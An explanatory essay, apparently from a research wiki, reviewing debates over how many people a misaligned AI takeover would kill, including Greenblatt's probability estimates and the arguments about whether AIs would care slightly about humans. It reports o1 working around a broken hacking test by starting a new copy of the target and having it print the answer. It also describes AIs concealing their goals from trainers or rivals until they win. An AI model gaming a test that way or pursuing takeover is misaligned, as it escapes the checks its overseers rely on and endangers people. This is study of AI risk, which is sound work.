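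Training may have given an AI harmful goals that involve humans, such as preferences about people that aren't for their wellbeing. It might rewire everyone to approve of it, or want Earth specifically as the site for a giant data centre. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected much on its values would be unlikely to keep such goals, because it would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the humans who happen to be alive. He also mentions that someone might harm humans, or pay the AI to harm them, to threaten others who care about them. That could leave people in a condition worse than death.

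### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt reached his 2025 estimates by combining these possibilities. He begins with industrial expansion:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least slight concern.
2. There is a 20% chance that slight concern is not enough, because of impatience, racing or irrationality. That leaves an 80% chance that it is enough, and 85% × 80% is 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
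3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs have much more than slight concern, and would spend over a thousandth of their resources on keeping people alive. This would overcome many of the obstacles, so he reduces the 20% to 15%. The chance that people are safe from industry becomes 85% × 85%, or about 72%.
4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which improves the odds a little further.

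He estimates about a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Averaged over all outcomes, he expects it to kill about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that average, and other outcomes where a large fraction die and outcomes with fewer deaths account for about 7 each.

He then adds the other two causes:

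| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large fraction die |
| Harmful goals that involve humans | 4% | A further 4% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |

The figures for the takeover assume that industry does not cause extinction. The three risks of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt gives as about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that around 35% of people die. This adds about 26% of humanity (75% × 35%) to the expected fatalities, for a total of around 50%.

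He does not explain how he arrives at 35%, but his total fits his other inputs. On average, 71% of people survive the industry and 75% survive the takeover. If half of humanity dies in the milder cases of harmful goals, about 94% survive those goals. If the three causes are independent, the overall survival rate is 71% × 75% × 94%, or 50%.

Greenblatt calls the exercise low-effort and very speculative, but it is still useful because it shows where someone would have to disagree with him to get a very different answer.

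### Which input matters most

Greenblatt's figure of 15% for extinction by industry is the same as his chance that the AIs lack slight concern. This fits his view that indifferent AIs with all the power would kill everyone. One can therefore vary the chance of slight concern, which we can call *c*, and see how the total changes. If industry kills everyone whenever slight concern is missing, and the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is:

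1 − (*c* × 0.96 × 0.95)

The other two numbers are the chances of avoiding extinction from harmful goals and from the takeover. With *c* at 85%, the formula gives 22%, slightly below Greenblatt's total because it allows for overlap between the causes. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as he had them:

| Change | Chance of extinction | Expected fatalities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
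| Harmful goals are twice as likely | 26% | 53% |
| Slight concern fails twice as often | up to 32% | up to 57% |
| The takeover is twice as deadly | 27% | 67% |
| Slight concern is missing twice as often (*c* = 70%) | 36% | 59% |
| Slight concern is as likely as not (*c* = 50%) | 54% | 71% |
| Slight concern is unlikely (*c* = 12.5%) | 89% | 93% |

The chance of extinction depends mostly on how likely slight concern is. Expected fatalities also depend heavily on how violent the takeover is, and doubling the deaths from violence raises expected fatalities more than doubling the chance that slight concern is missing does. But people disagree far more about the likelihood of slight concern than about the violence. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions could not put that likelihood above 10 to 15%, and based most of it on trade with aliens.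 The last row uses the middle of that range, and that change alone takes expected fatalities past Levin's 89%.

Greenblatt also defends slight concern less than any other input in the post. He lists its possible sources but says he ran out of time to discuss them in detail. When readers questioned him, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping humans alive, and a 75% chance that trade would give them reason to spend that much. The second estimate assumes that the AIs care about trade with distant or unreachable parties and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. By then he was also somewhat less optimistic, and put the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%.

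If those two chances are independent and the conditions on trade always hold, there is an 84% chance that at least one source of concern is present, close to his original 85%. Both assumptions are optimistic. Greenblatt agrees that the two sources are linked. If he learned that humans, after long reflection, would not care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less from both trade and the AI's own values. The conditions on trade might also fail. If they hold only half the time, the chance of slight concern falls to 59%, and the chance of extinction rises to 46%.

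## The dispute over whether slight concern would save anyone

Extinction-focused researchers, chiefly Yudkowsky and Soares, doubt that an AI would want to keep people alive. They also doubt that a slight wish to do so would leave the people who exist now alive and recognisable. Much of the argument took place in the comments under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). A 2024 forum post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, reprinted the main exchanges because its author felt they were unresolved.

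### Whether caring a little is easier than caring a lot

Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He thinks the hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing, which is necessary even if it cares only slightly. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made the same point about respect for the wishes of existing beings, writing that the alignment problem would be 90% solved if anyone had reason to expect an AI to have such respect.

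In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares says he would be happy with a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand. But he considers this generosity a human value that other minds need not share. People can be fond of an ant queen and hope she gets what she wants without her being fond of them.

Christiano replied that humans are the only known example of a smart mind, and they are slightly kind. By "kindness" he means caring whether weak creatures get what they want, simply because those creatures exist. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on such kindness. He understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and he found it striking that they were so confident AIs would be a million times less kind than humans.

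Human kindness is some evidence about whether AIs will be kind, though only from one case. One could object that people are picking a trait humans happen to have and then expecting AIs to share it. Christiano agrees that this would be a good objection if people had predicted that AIs will like art, since they would have thought of art only because humans happen to like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI will be kind, even if the species itself is not, so humans did not choose the question because of their own kindness.

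As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from a long series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, could not track favours and kinship exactly, and used empathy to predict one another. *Niceness is unnatural* discusses a related cause: people can often tell when someone is only pretending to care, so sincere care is an advantage. In Yudkowsky's view, aliens might have a 5% chance of becoming kind by a similar route, and AIs almost none.

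Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the length of the list. If one rare accident had made humans kind, humans could easily be an extreme case. But if ten separate factors each added a little, other minds would probably have some factors of their own, and the totals should vary less between kinds of mind. He names several for AIs: developers train them in settings where kindness to people works well, the AIs learn by imitating humans, and everyone they deal with expects them to seem kind. He thinks a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

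Christiano did find one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human drives while our ancestors were not very smart, and if it had kept shaping those drives as our ancestors got smarter, it would eventually have removed their kindness. Developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, but he thinks this would remove its kindness only if being kind made it do worse in training.

Other readers thought Christiano was overestimating human kindness. One pointed out that people spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs than on animal welfare, so a slight preference for kindness can easily be outweighed by stronger preferences. Christiano had already said that people kill cows because they gain something significant by it, and would not do so for an arbitrarily small gain. His argument depends on an AI gaining very little by killing people, and he estimates the gain at a billionth of its resources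 or less. Another reader noted that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and that people are often kind only to their own group. Christiano's argument is weaker against this objection, because an AI that learned kindness from people might also learn to withhold it from outsiders.

Soares gave some ground during the exchange. He was not sure he would put more than 90% on his own view, and by the end he was moving somewhat towards expecting an AI with random goals to keep existing people around and warp them to suit its preferences. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly raised the chance of this outcome to at least one in a thousand.

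### Replacing people with something better

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans". He doesn't expect this to save existing humans, because the AI might build an improved version and discard the original. He compares the AI to people who want to preserve the natural environment but, with enough power, might also end the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their taste. Soares thinks an AI that treated humanity the same way would produce a facsimile of it.

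*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), develops this objection. It describes an AI that has picked up millions of preferences and spends a billionth of the universe on one of them, "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences would still affect how it treated people. Just as conservationists might remove larvae that eat their hosts alive from nature, the AI would probably want to change things about humans.

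An AI's slight concern for people could also take many forms. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals matter nearly as much as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations. They don't expect an AI to come to care about people in this way at all, and think that if one did, the result would be much stranger.

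Readers suggested more familiar comparisons. Someone who wants a pet can sometimes make do with a plush toy, so an AI that wants humans around might make do with a simpler imitation. People who love dogs still like to make them prettier and more obedient. Most people would not want to take their friends apart and rebuild them, but the reader who raised the dog example expects an AI to care about humans more as people care about animals than as they care about friends.

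Christiano replies that an AI with even a little of the ordinary kind of concern would notice that people objected. Someone who tries to help and finds the help unwelcome will usually try something else. He asked Soares to imagine humans meeting a weaker species that could talk and had preferences about as coherent as ours. Some of these creatures fear that humans will "help" them in a way they would consider as bad as murder. Christiano thinks their fear would be mistaken, and that only an unusual sort of utilitarian would treat them like that.

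Soares worried mainly that the creatures' preferences might be so inconsistent that they would agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He gave the example of teenagers who might permanently commit to foolish philosophies if they had the power. Christiano answered that an AI could avoid killing people by respecting their autonomy, without working out what they would want after ideal reflection. Christiano's argument is stronger on whether people survive, since a civilisation that slowly ruins itself with an AI's help has not died in the takeover. Soares's example is a better argument that survivors could have a bad future.

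Vladimir Nesov suggested that in the simplest version of this concern, the AI sets aside some resources for people and leaves them alone. Another comment, under *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that an AI with this sort of respect for boundaries would have no reason to create humans if there were none, but would avoid trampling on those who already exist. This helps answer the objection about substitutes, because improved humans could satisfy an AI that wants there to be humans, but not one that wants to leave these particular people alone.

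Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that such a wish would last. He thinks an AI of roughly human ability might well start out caring about existing people, but its idea of kindness would change as it became far more intelligent and understood the world differently. It might see no reason to favour whoever happened to be alive over better beings it could create. Habryka compares this to the way people stopped caring about the gods in the sky because the idea no longer made sense to them, not because they had become harsher towards the gods. He suspects that, after enough reflection, he too would give no special weight to beings who happened to be alive in 2022.

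Greenblatt found it implausible that reflection would lead most humans to let people die who wanted to live. Another reader argued that an AI with any kindness would foresee where its reflection was leading and avoid results that horrified it. The reply in the thread was that the process need not horrify the AI, because plenty of people have reasoned their way to moral views that they endorse and that appal others.

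### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

In his 2024 essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky replies to people who think superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun. The share of sunlight that falls on it is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere with that larger radius:

(6.4 million)² ÷ (4 × (150 billion)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

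An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to hand it over. He also couldn't give $77 to everything that somebody might think worth the money, because he would run out before making three billion such gifts.

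He also considers whether people could buy the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

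This shows that the two countries do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but not that Freedonia does better by trading than by taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not always value Native Americans' labour more than their land. An AI would keep people alive for trade only if they could produce more from the sunlight they use than the AI could, and he thinks it would be odd if they could.

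Some AIs might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects that companies would consider such an AI a commercial failure and build a more ambitious one, because the tenacity that makes an AI good at hard problems also makes it profitable. His example of this tenacity is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. In a hacking test, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of that computer and had it print the answer. He adds that even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work, because that would be the least trouble.

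Yudkowsky's argument is a good reply to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system, or on trade with humans, to keep people safe, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who thinks an AI might want people to live. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, saying that he is arguing against the claim that AIs will spare Earth even if they don't care about it. Arnault could spend $77 on a Lego set, but Yudkowsky's point is that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

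Yudkowsky notes that an AI that wanted people to survive would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He thinks nobody can use machine learning to make an AI want this, but leaves the argument for another time.

One of his more technical remarks closely resembles Christiano's reasoning. He writes that if training gives an AI a jumble of a hundred different goals, at least one of them can probably always benefit from a little more energy, and that this is enough to make the AI want to enclose the Sun. Christiano says that if an AI's preferences are a jumble, at least one of them is probably slightly kind. Both could be right about the same AI. It would then matter how the AI chose between a goal that always benefited from more energy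 and a slight wish to spare people.

### Peaches and apples

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI's slight wish to keep humans around would always lose to its stronger wishes. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys peaches on every trip, rather than apples 1% of the time, unless they get tired of peaches or like variety for its own sake. In the same way, an AI that liked having humans around but preferred what it could do with another galaxy would take the galaxy, no matter how many it already had.

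The dispute matters because of the size of the sacrifice. Matolcsi, who proposed paying AIs in simulations to spare people, cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about three galaxies a year move permanently out of reach, or one in five billion of those still reachable. A month's delay would therefore lose an AI a quarter of a galaxy, which is only one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies but amounts to 25 billion stars if a galaxy has a hundred billion.

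Two AIs could both be described in everyday speech as caring slightly about people and still make that choice differently. One values human survival as much as a million stars, and values every extra star as much as the last. It will not wait a month, because the delay would lose it 25 billion stars. The other sets aside a billionth of whatever it has for keeping people alive. On Ord's figures that is 15 galaxies, sixty times what a month's delay would lose, so it waits.

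Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means only the second kind, where the AI gives up the resources when it has to choose. He accepts that an AI could prefer a world with humans in it and still have that preference outweighed by the size of the universe, but he would call that a slight preference. This definition makes it easier to defend his claim that slight concern would usually be enough, but it also makes slight concern less likely, because AIs of the first kind no longer count towards his 85% chance that it exists.

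The reader who had raised the example doubted that the second kind is natural for an AI. Humans often behave that way, and so might a mind whose factions each get a share of its resources, but the reader thought it a bad description of an agent produced by reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for achieving results. Someone else called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to ignore scale as humans do, because the same habit would make it worse at many other things. Greenblatt answered that it isn't obvious to him that every advanced mind would value resources in strict proportion to their amount, or care only about how matter ends up arranged.

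The same reader suggested that weak preferences do even worse in long plans. Suppose an AI chooses somewhat at random, and 1% of the time it picks the option it likes less, which here is saving Earth. If saving Earth took one decision, Earth would have a 1% chance. If it took five in a row, the chance would be one in ten billion, because the AI could change its mind at each step. This is only a toy model, and an AI that could commit itself to a plan would not have this problem.

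Another reader accepted that an AI might divide its resources into shares, but pointed out that it might care about a vast number of other things as much as it cared about humans. The galaxies lost through delay might also matter more to it than the small share it had set aside for people. Or it might choose the best use for each block of resources separately and never choose humans. This reader thought there was at most about a 25% chance that an AI's own niceness would save people, and personally favoured a much lower figure. Greenblatt gives 35%.

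Competition could also eliminate slight concern for humans. If AIs keep building new AIs and fighting over resources, those that spend nothing on humans may gradually replace those that spend a little. Christiano answers this sort of worry by arguing that a billionth is too small a handicap for selection to remove. Others noted that a patient AI could behave exactly like its most ruthless competitors until it had won, then act on its kinder preferences. That would not help people who died in the meantime.

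### Relying on outsiders

Greenblatt puts more weight on trade with aliens or distant agents than on an AI's own kindness, but extinction-focused researchers are especially sceptical of such trade. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* said that this kind of argument reeks of giving up. The commenter wrote that people hope for helpful aliens once they have lost hope of solving the problem themselves, and that what anyone does now hardly affects whether that help comes.

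In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also written for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such hopes to the hope of a miracle cure. They argue that if a friend is about to drink poison, you shout that they will die, without stopping to explain that a brilliant doctor might save them and leave them paralysed from the neck down.

Soares also questioned whether people in branches of history where alignment succeeds could and would give AIs resources in exchange for sparing people in branches where it fails. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may be unsure of an outcome that is already nearly settled, in which case almost all future branches go the same way. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, about one branch in 40 billion trillion succeeds. On Ord's figures, the people in that branch would have about 1.5 billion trillion stars, or a twenty-fifth of a star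 for each branch that failed. They would also have to guess whether a given AI's goal was to make paperclips or gold obelisks, and they might prefer to use their wealth for themselves.

Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly that bad. He also thinks the comparison should start much earlier, perhaps 200 years ago, because an AI would only have to believe that some civilisation much like ours succeeded. The people running his simulations could learn what an AI wanted by watching it instead of guessing. A few of them could contribute from their own share even if the rest refused.

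But a buyer might not want people to be alive and free. One reader of Greenblatt's post argued that some buyers would be collectors who preferred humanity frozen in its original state, and that stored copies would suit the widest range of buyers. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people would consider about as bad as death.

Greenblatt, Christiano and Matolcsi do not propose relying on any of this. In the same discussion where he first gave odds on survival, Greenblatt wrote that it seemed "totally insane to depend on this". Matolcsi says that building an unaligned AI that escapes human control would still be a terrible idea. Soares says he does not claim high confidence that people won't get a small future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid. The accusation of giving up therefore fits few of the people it is aimed at, since they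 would not risk humanity's future on their forecast.

Rescue would also depend partly on what people do now. In Matolcsi's proposal, the rescuers are civilisations that solved alignment, and Greenblatt notes that work on alignment affects how much they have to offer. Habryka finds the case for trade stronger than the case for kindness, but observes that it is somewhat circular, because humans can bargain with AIs only if they have some chance of staying in control.

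### What kind of mind an AI would be

Most of these arguments depend on what happens to an AI's preferences as it becomes more intelligent. Christiano expects a mind with many loosely connected preferences, some of which survive because there is no strong pressure against them. He says he knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care about people at all. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to examine its preferences, rework them and then pursue the result as far as it can. They mostly would not expect a young AI's concern for people, if it had any, to survive that process.

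Readers of *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* say the two sides also differ on how misalignment is likely to arise. An AI that learns a distorted version of what its trainers wanted will probably keep some concern for people, but one that learns to please its trainers while pursuing unrelated goals may have none.

One reader complained that the original exchange considered every possible mind, when the AIs people are likely to build will have learned much from human language. This makes slight concern more likely than it would be in a mind picked at random. But the kind behaviour of today's models does not show whether they have kind preferences, or whether such preferences would last. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. A reader of Greenblatt's notes thinks that today's models seem to have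 a mixture of motives that includes kindness, but still gave about even odds that a more capable AI would end up devoted to whichever motive was strongest.

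## Why they call it urgent anyway

Christiano, Shulman and Greenblatt want to prevent a takeover even if they are right about slight concern. They think it would probably kill a huge number of people, take control away from the survivors and make the long-run future much worse. Greenblatt also thinks nobody should rely on a forecast as uncertain as his. One of their critics adds that survivors could suffer fates worse than death.

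### Hundreds of millions of expected deaths

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that he hadn't thought much about how deadly a takeover would be. One reason was that he finds the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable "whether it's 10% or 50% or 90%".

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says he thinks that, on typical worldviews, people shouldn't act very differently if they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity instead of 90%. He thinks the same applies whether they put the chance of a takeover causing extinction at 10% or 90%.

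If the chance of a takeover is 22%, as Christiano estimated, and a takeover would kill 25% of the world's eight billion people on average, the expected number of deaths is 440 million, more than five times the death toll of the Second World War. If a takeover would kill 90%, the expected number is about 1.6 billion. Each person's chance of dying in a takeover is 5.5% in the first case and about 20% in the second.

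Most things worth doing to prevent 1.6 billion deaths are also worth doing to prevent 440 million, even though the first number is 3.6 times as large. If a government spent $1 billion on research that lowered the chance of a takeover by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save, in expectation, 200,000 lives at the lower fatality rate and 720,000 at the higher one. That is about $5,000 or $1,400 per life. American regulators often accept costs of several million dollars to prevent one death, so the research would be well worth funding at either rate.

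Christiano disagreed with a commenter who thought that a 95% chance of AI killing everyone should alarm people almost twice as much as a 50% chance. He replied that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was perhaps 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance of dying. He thought this difference was tiny compared with other things that affect people's decisions, such as whether they believe a takeover could happen at all. Another reader compared the situation to a house that might flood this week. They would probably take some precautions whether the chance was 30% or 80%, and would not do twice as much work because the odds had doubled.

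People disagree much more about the chance of a takeover than about how many it would kill. In a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, excerpted in *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, Shulman put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, partly because he expected people to have much more time to prepare. Elsewhere in the interview, he acknowledged that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of an AI disaster at a few percent or less. The table shows expected deaths for a sceptical estimate of 2%, Christiano's 22% and Shulman's one in four.

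| Chance of takeover | If 25% of people die | If 50% die | If 90% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 million | 80 million | 144 million |
| 22% | 440 million | 880 million | 1.6 billion |
| 25% | 500 million | 1 billion | 1.8 billion |

Someone who thinks a takeover is 2% likely and would kill nearly everyone expects fewer deaths than someone who thinks it is 22% likely and would kill one person in four. So the best way to attack this reason for urgency is to argue that a takeover is very unlikely, or that nobody can do much to prevent one, rather than that most people would survive.

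Greenblatt's claim has exceptions. The fatality rate matters a lot if preventing a takeover would itself cause deaths, for instance by delaying new medicines. He also notes that some measures could reduce deaths without stopping a takeover in the long run. Choosing among them requires knowing how people would die. Defences against engineered diseases would help if rogue AIs started pandemics during failed takeover attempts, but they would be useless against an AI that had already taken over and was boiling the oceans.

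### Living under AI rule

Christiano thinks handing control to AI would be a serious and irreversible decision, and likely a mistake even if it didn't lead to billions of deaths. People who had lost control could not correct anything that later went wrong, and they would depend on the AI's goodwill for the rest of their lives.

Shulman describes the protection people would lose. Humans are roughly equal in physical strength, and everyone else vastly outnumbers any one person. A criminal can't use stolen money to make a million copies of himself and staff every army on Earth. Even a dictator needs a large coalition. In a democracy, the soldiers and police come largely from the majority, so they are less likely to shoot at people protesting an unpopular government action. If the soldiers and police are AI systems that dislike the existing order, none of this would reliably protect people's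 lives or property.

A comfortable arrangement might also be brief. Shulman considers AI minds that run a thousand times faster than human ones and so experience a thousand years in one calendar year. If a society of such minds fought a war or seized all human property once every thousand of its own years, people could expect to be dead within a calendar year.

Some people who have thought about disempowerment are much less worried about what it would be like. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) discusses the priorities of longtermists, who consider improving the very distant future especially important. In the comments, the philosopher William MacAskill estimated that, given disempowerment, the human species has perhaps an 80% or higher chance of lasting beyond 2100. He also thinks that in most such scenarios humans would generally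 feel "pretty fine with it". The 80% is compatible with billions of deaths, since a species can survive with few members, but his remark about how people would feel directly challenges Christiano's view.

A commenter on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* objects to using one word for two different situations. In one, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but live very well, and AIs generally treat them decently. In the other, AIs keep humans poor and oppressed. The commenter calls the first situation "OK" and roughly what to expect from AI. A small share could be enough to live on, because if AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, 1% of it would be ten times what the whole world produces today.

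Another commenter, arguing with people who expect survivors, pointed out that the wolves of 20,000 years ago would not have chosen what has become of wolves and dogs since. Whether this matters to someone depends on how much they value governing themselves. Most respondents to the small forum poll on AGI did not consider disempowerment doom.

Shulman's point about protection is harder to dismiss, because it applies even to someone who cares only about comfort. But it is weaker if the AI can commit itself permanently. An AI that changed its own code so that it could never harm humans, as Matolcsi proposes, might keep people safe for longer than any human government has lasted. Losing control is therefore clearly bad for survivors if the AI might later stop treating them well, but only arguably bad if its commitment is permanent.

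### A worse long-run future

Greenblatt expects that even a takeover without extinction would make the future much less good. He is thinking particularly of the "cosmic endowment", all the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach. Christiano says he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent and flourishing civilisation, not just about whether people literally die. According to a commenter who explained Shlegeris's position, Shlegeris would consider it a very bad outcome if AIs kept most people alive but controlled the vast majority of resources. He thinks the loss of those resources accounts for most of the harm.

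They largely agree with Soares that whether people end up dead, in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid matters little compared with what happens to the rest of the universe. MacAskill likewise thinks that AI safety is about who guides the future. He expects AI to spread to the stars in essentially every case where it disempowers humanity. He thinks there is a less than 1% chance that something happens by 2100 to stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, but a more than 50% chance that something happens by then to meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth's civilisation.

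If a few billion people survived a takeover but had no control, they would have about as little influence on distant galaxies as if they had died. Someone who cares mostly about those galaxies would therefore lose nearly as much in a takeover that spares everyone as in one that kills everyone. This helps explain why Greenblatt thinks even the chance of extinction should rarely change what people do.

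A comment under *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* describes an AI that leaves humanity the Solar System and keeps the four billion galaxies that people could otherwise have reached. This is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but plenty of people would not call it doom. Another participant thought people could reasonably call it absurd to group the loss of resources that nobody has or counts on today with the immediate, violent death of everyone alive.

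Even a longtermist needs to believe that preventing a takeover would make a lasting difference. Hutchinson doubts that people can predictably affect much over trillions of years, because the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries. A dictatorship, for example, has often ended when the dictator died. She used to consider extinction one of the few clear exceptions.

An AI need not die, and Shulman gives a more general reason to expect a takeover's effects to last. Technology can't keep transforming society for a million years, because progress slows as it approaches physical limits. If a society keeps changing and some of the states it might enter are permanent, it will eventually enter one. If one election in 50 produced a dictator who programmed AI police to enforce the regime forever, democracy could not last a billion years.

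A commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested that the first missions to other galaxies could also lock in the values of whoever sent them. Hutchinson replied that faster probes might later overtake the early ones, though she granted that such missions were a more plausible way to lock in the future than many others. She remains unsure how to rank such risks against extinction.

The other assumption is that AIs would use the future worse than people would. Christiano concedes that an AI-run future might not be objectively terrible. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* goes further, suggesting that if AIs are conscious or have preferences of their own, then on a standard utilitarian view it may matter little in itself that they don't share human preferences. Responding to an argument of this kind, Greenblatt wrote that keeping unaligned AIs from controlling resources makes sense even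 on a utilitarian view that gives great weight to the far future, but he did not set out his case there.

Greenblatt raised another doubt about this reason in 2023, when he thought it plausible that acausal trade would eventually make the universe look much the same whether AIs or humans took control. He added that alignment would still matter, because it affects how much humans have to trade with. He also warned that anyone who cares about people alive today should perhaps be very worried about what happens before then.

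Christiano's concession weakens the argument less than it might seem. If an AI-run future would be half as good as a human-run one, a 22% chance of takeover reduces the expected value of the future by 11%. If it would be 90% as good, the loss is 2.2%, which is still enormous to anyone who thinks the future could contain billions of inhabited galaxies. The argument fails only if AIs would do about as well as humans or better.

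Anyone who worries that misaligned AI could ruin the future also has reason to worry about a human tyrant with obedient AIs, who could ruin it too. When MacAskill asked attendees at a February 2026 summit to rank problems by priority, they put AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second. Only 16 people answered, so this is weak evidence of what longtermists think, but it shows that some of them do not consider a takeover the obvious top priority.

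### Fates worse than death

Christiano argues that an AI with messy preferences would probably have some concern for weaker beings. A commenter asked why such an AI might not also spend a trillionth of its resources watching its enemies suffer or exercising arbitrary power over others. From a purely selfish point of view, the commenter might prefer an AI that killed everyone.

The commenter later complained that when Christiano and Shulman talk about AIs keeping people alive, they don't immediately add that survivors might suffer terribly, or they say it so vaguely that readers miss it. People who read about a trace of kindness might imagine a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a small utopia. Christiano does say that tiny levels of kindness would be enough for AIs to make a trivial effort "to make life good for a weak species".

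This objection is awkward for Christiano because tormenting eight billion people would take as little of an AI's resources as sheltering them. Another forum user argued that powerful people have an urge to dominate others as well as an urge to be charitable, and that great differences in power bring out more of the urge to dominate. Some powerless people would live in pleasant charity zones, but many would live in zones run by someone less kind.

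The AI's motive need not be cruel. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* listed weak preferences an AI might have about Earth, such as making everyone as law-abiding as possible, or creating lots of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Another reader thought many people would fear becoming software in an alien zoo more than dying, especially religious people who hope their souls will live on.

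Christiano replied that he had never ruled out AIs with preferences that conflict with people's, and that his estimate of a 50% chance of death included AIs whose preferences about humans were incompatible with human survival. But he thinks training gives AIs much less reason to become spiteful than evolution gave humans, because he can't see how spite would help an AI during training. An AI might learn to make threats, but mostly as a means to something else. The commenter suggested that spite could still arise if developers trained AIs to compete with one another, or if they tried to teach an AI a sense of justice and gave it a wish to punish.

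Greenblatt also mentions threats, and thinks AIs with distorted preferences about humans could fill the universe with things that are somewhat bad overall, though the result would probably be much less bad than a universe designed for suffering.

Even a small chance of a terrible fate could matter a great deal. If one takeover in a hundred left everyone alive in a condition ten times as bad as death, that would be as bad as adding ten percentage points to expected fatalities. Greenblatt's estimate of 50% does not fully reflect such outcomes. If an AI alters someone in a way they would find worse than death, he counts that as one death, the same as a painless one.

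Nobody has a good estimate of how likely fates worse than death are, and Christiano questions whether preventing a takeover would make them less likely. He doesn't think misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk of vast suffering, and he isn't sure misalignment raises that risk at all. Humans with obedient AIs could also be cruel or make threats. If he is right, the possibility of such fates is a good reason to fear powerful AI, but a weaker reason to fear misaligned AI in particular.

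### A forecast too uncertain to rely on

Greenblatt, who called it insane to depend on people surviving, has described his own position as modest. He thought people should be pretty confused about the question and saw a decent number of good reasons AIs might keep humans alive, but he was not confident of survival overall.

In his 2025 notes, he put the chance that industry kills everyone at 15%. After discussing the notes with readers, he revised his estimates again and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. Much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

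Readers also raised possibilities that could change the forecast. If an AI cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans, protecting all of them might take far more resources than protecting people alone. Another reader expected more deaths than Greenblatt did, and worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking launch orders, then rebuild with whatever robots and factories were left. If several AIs with different goals were competing, each might have reason to strike first.

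Uncertainty alone does not raise the expected number of deaths. Someone who thinks a takeover is equally likely to kill 10% or 90% of people expects it to kill 50% on average, just like someone who is sure of 50%. The forecast could also be too pessimistic.

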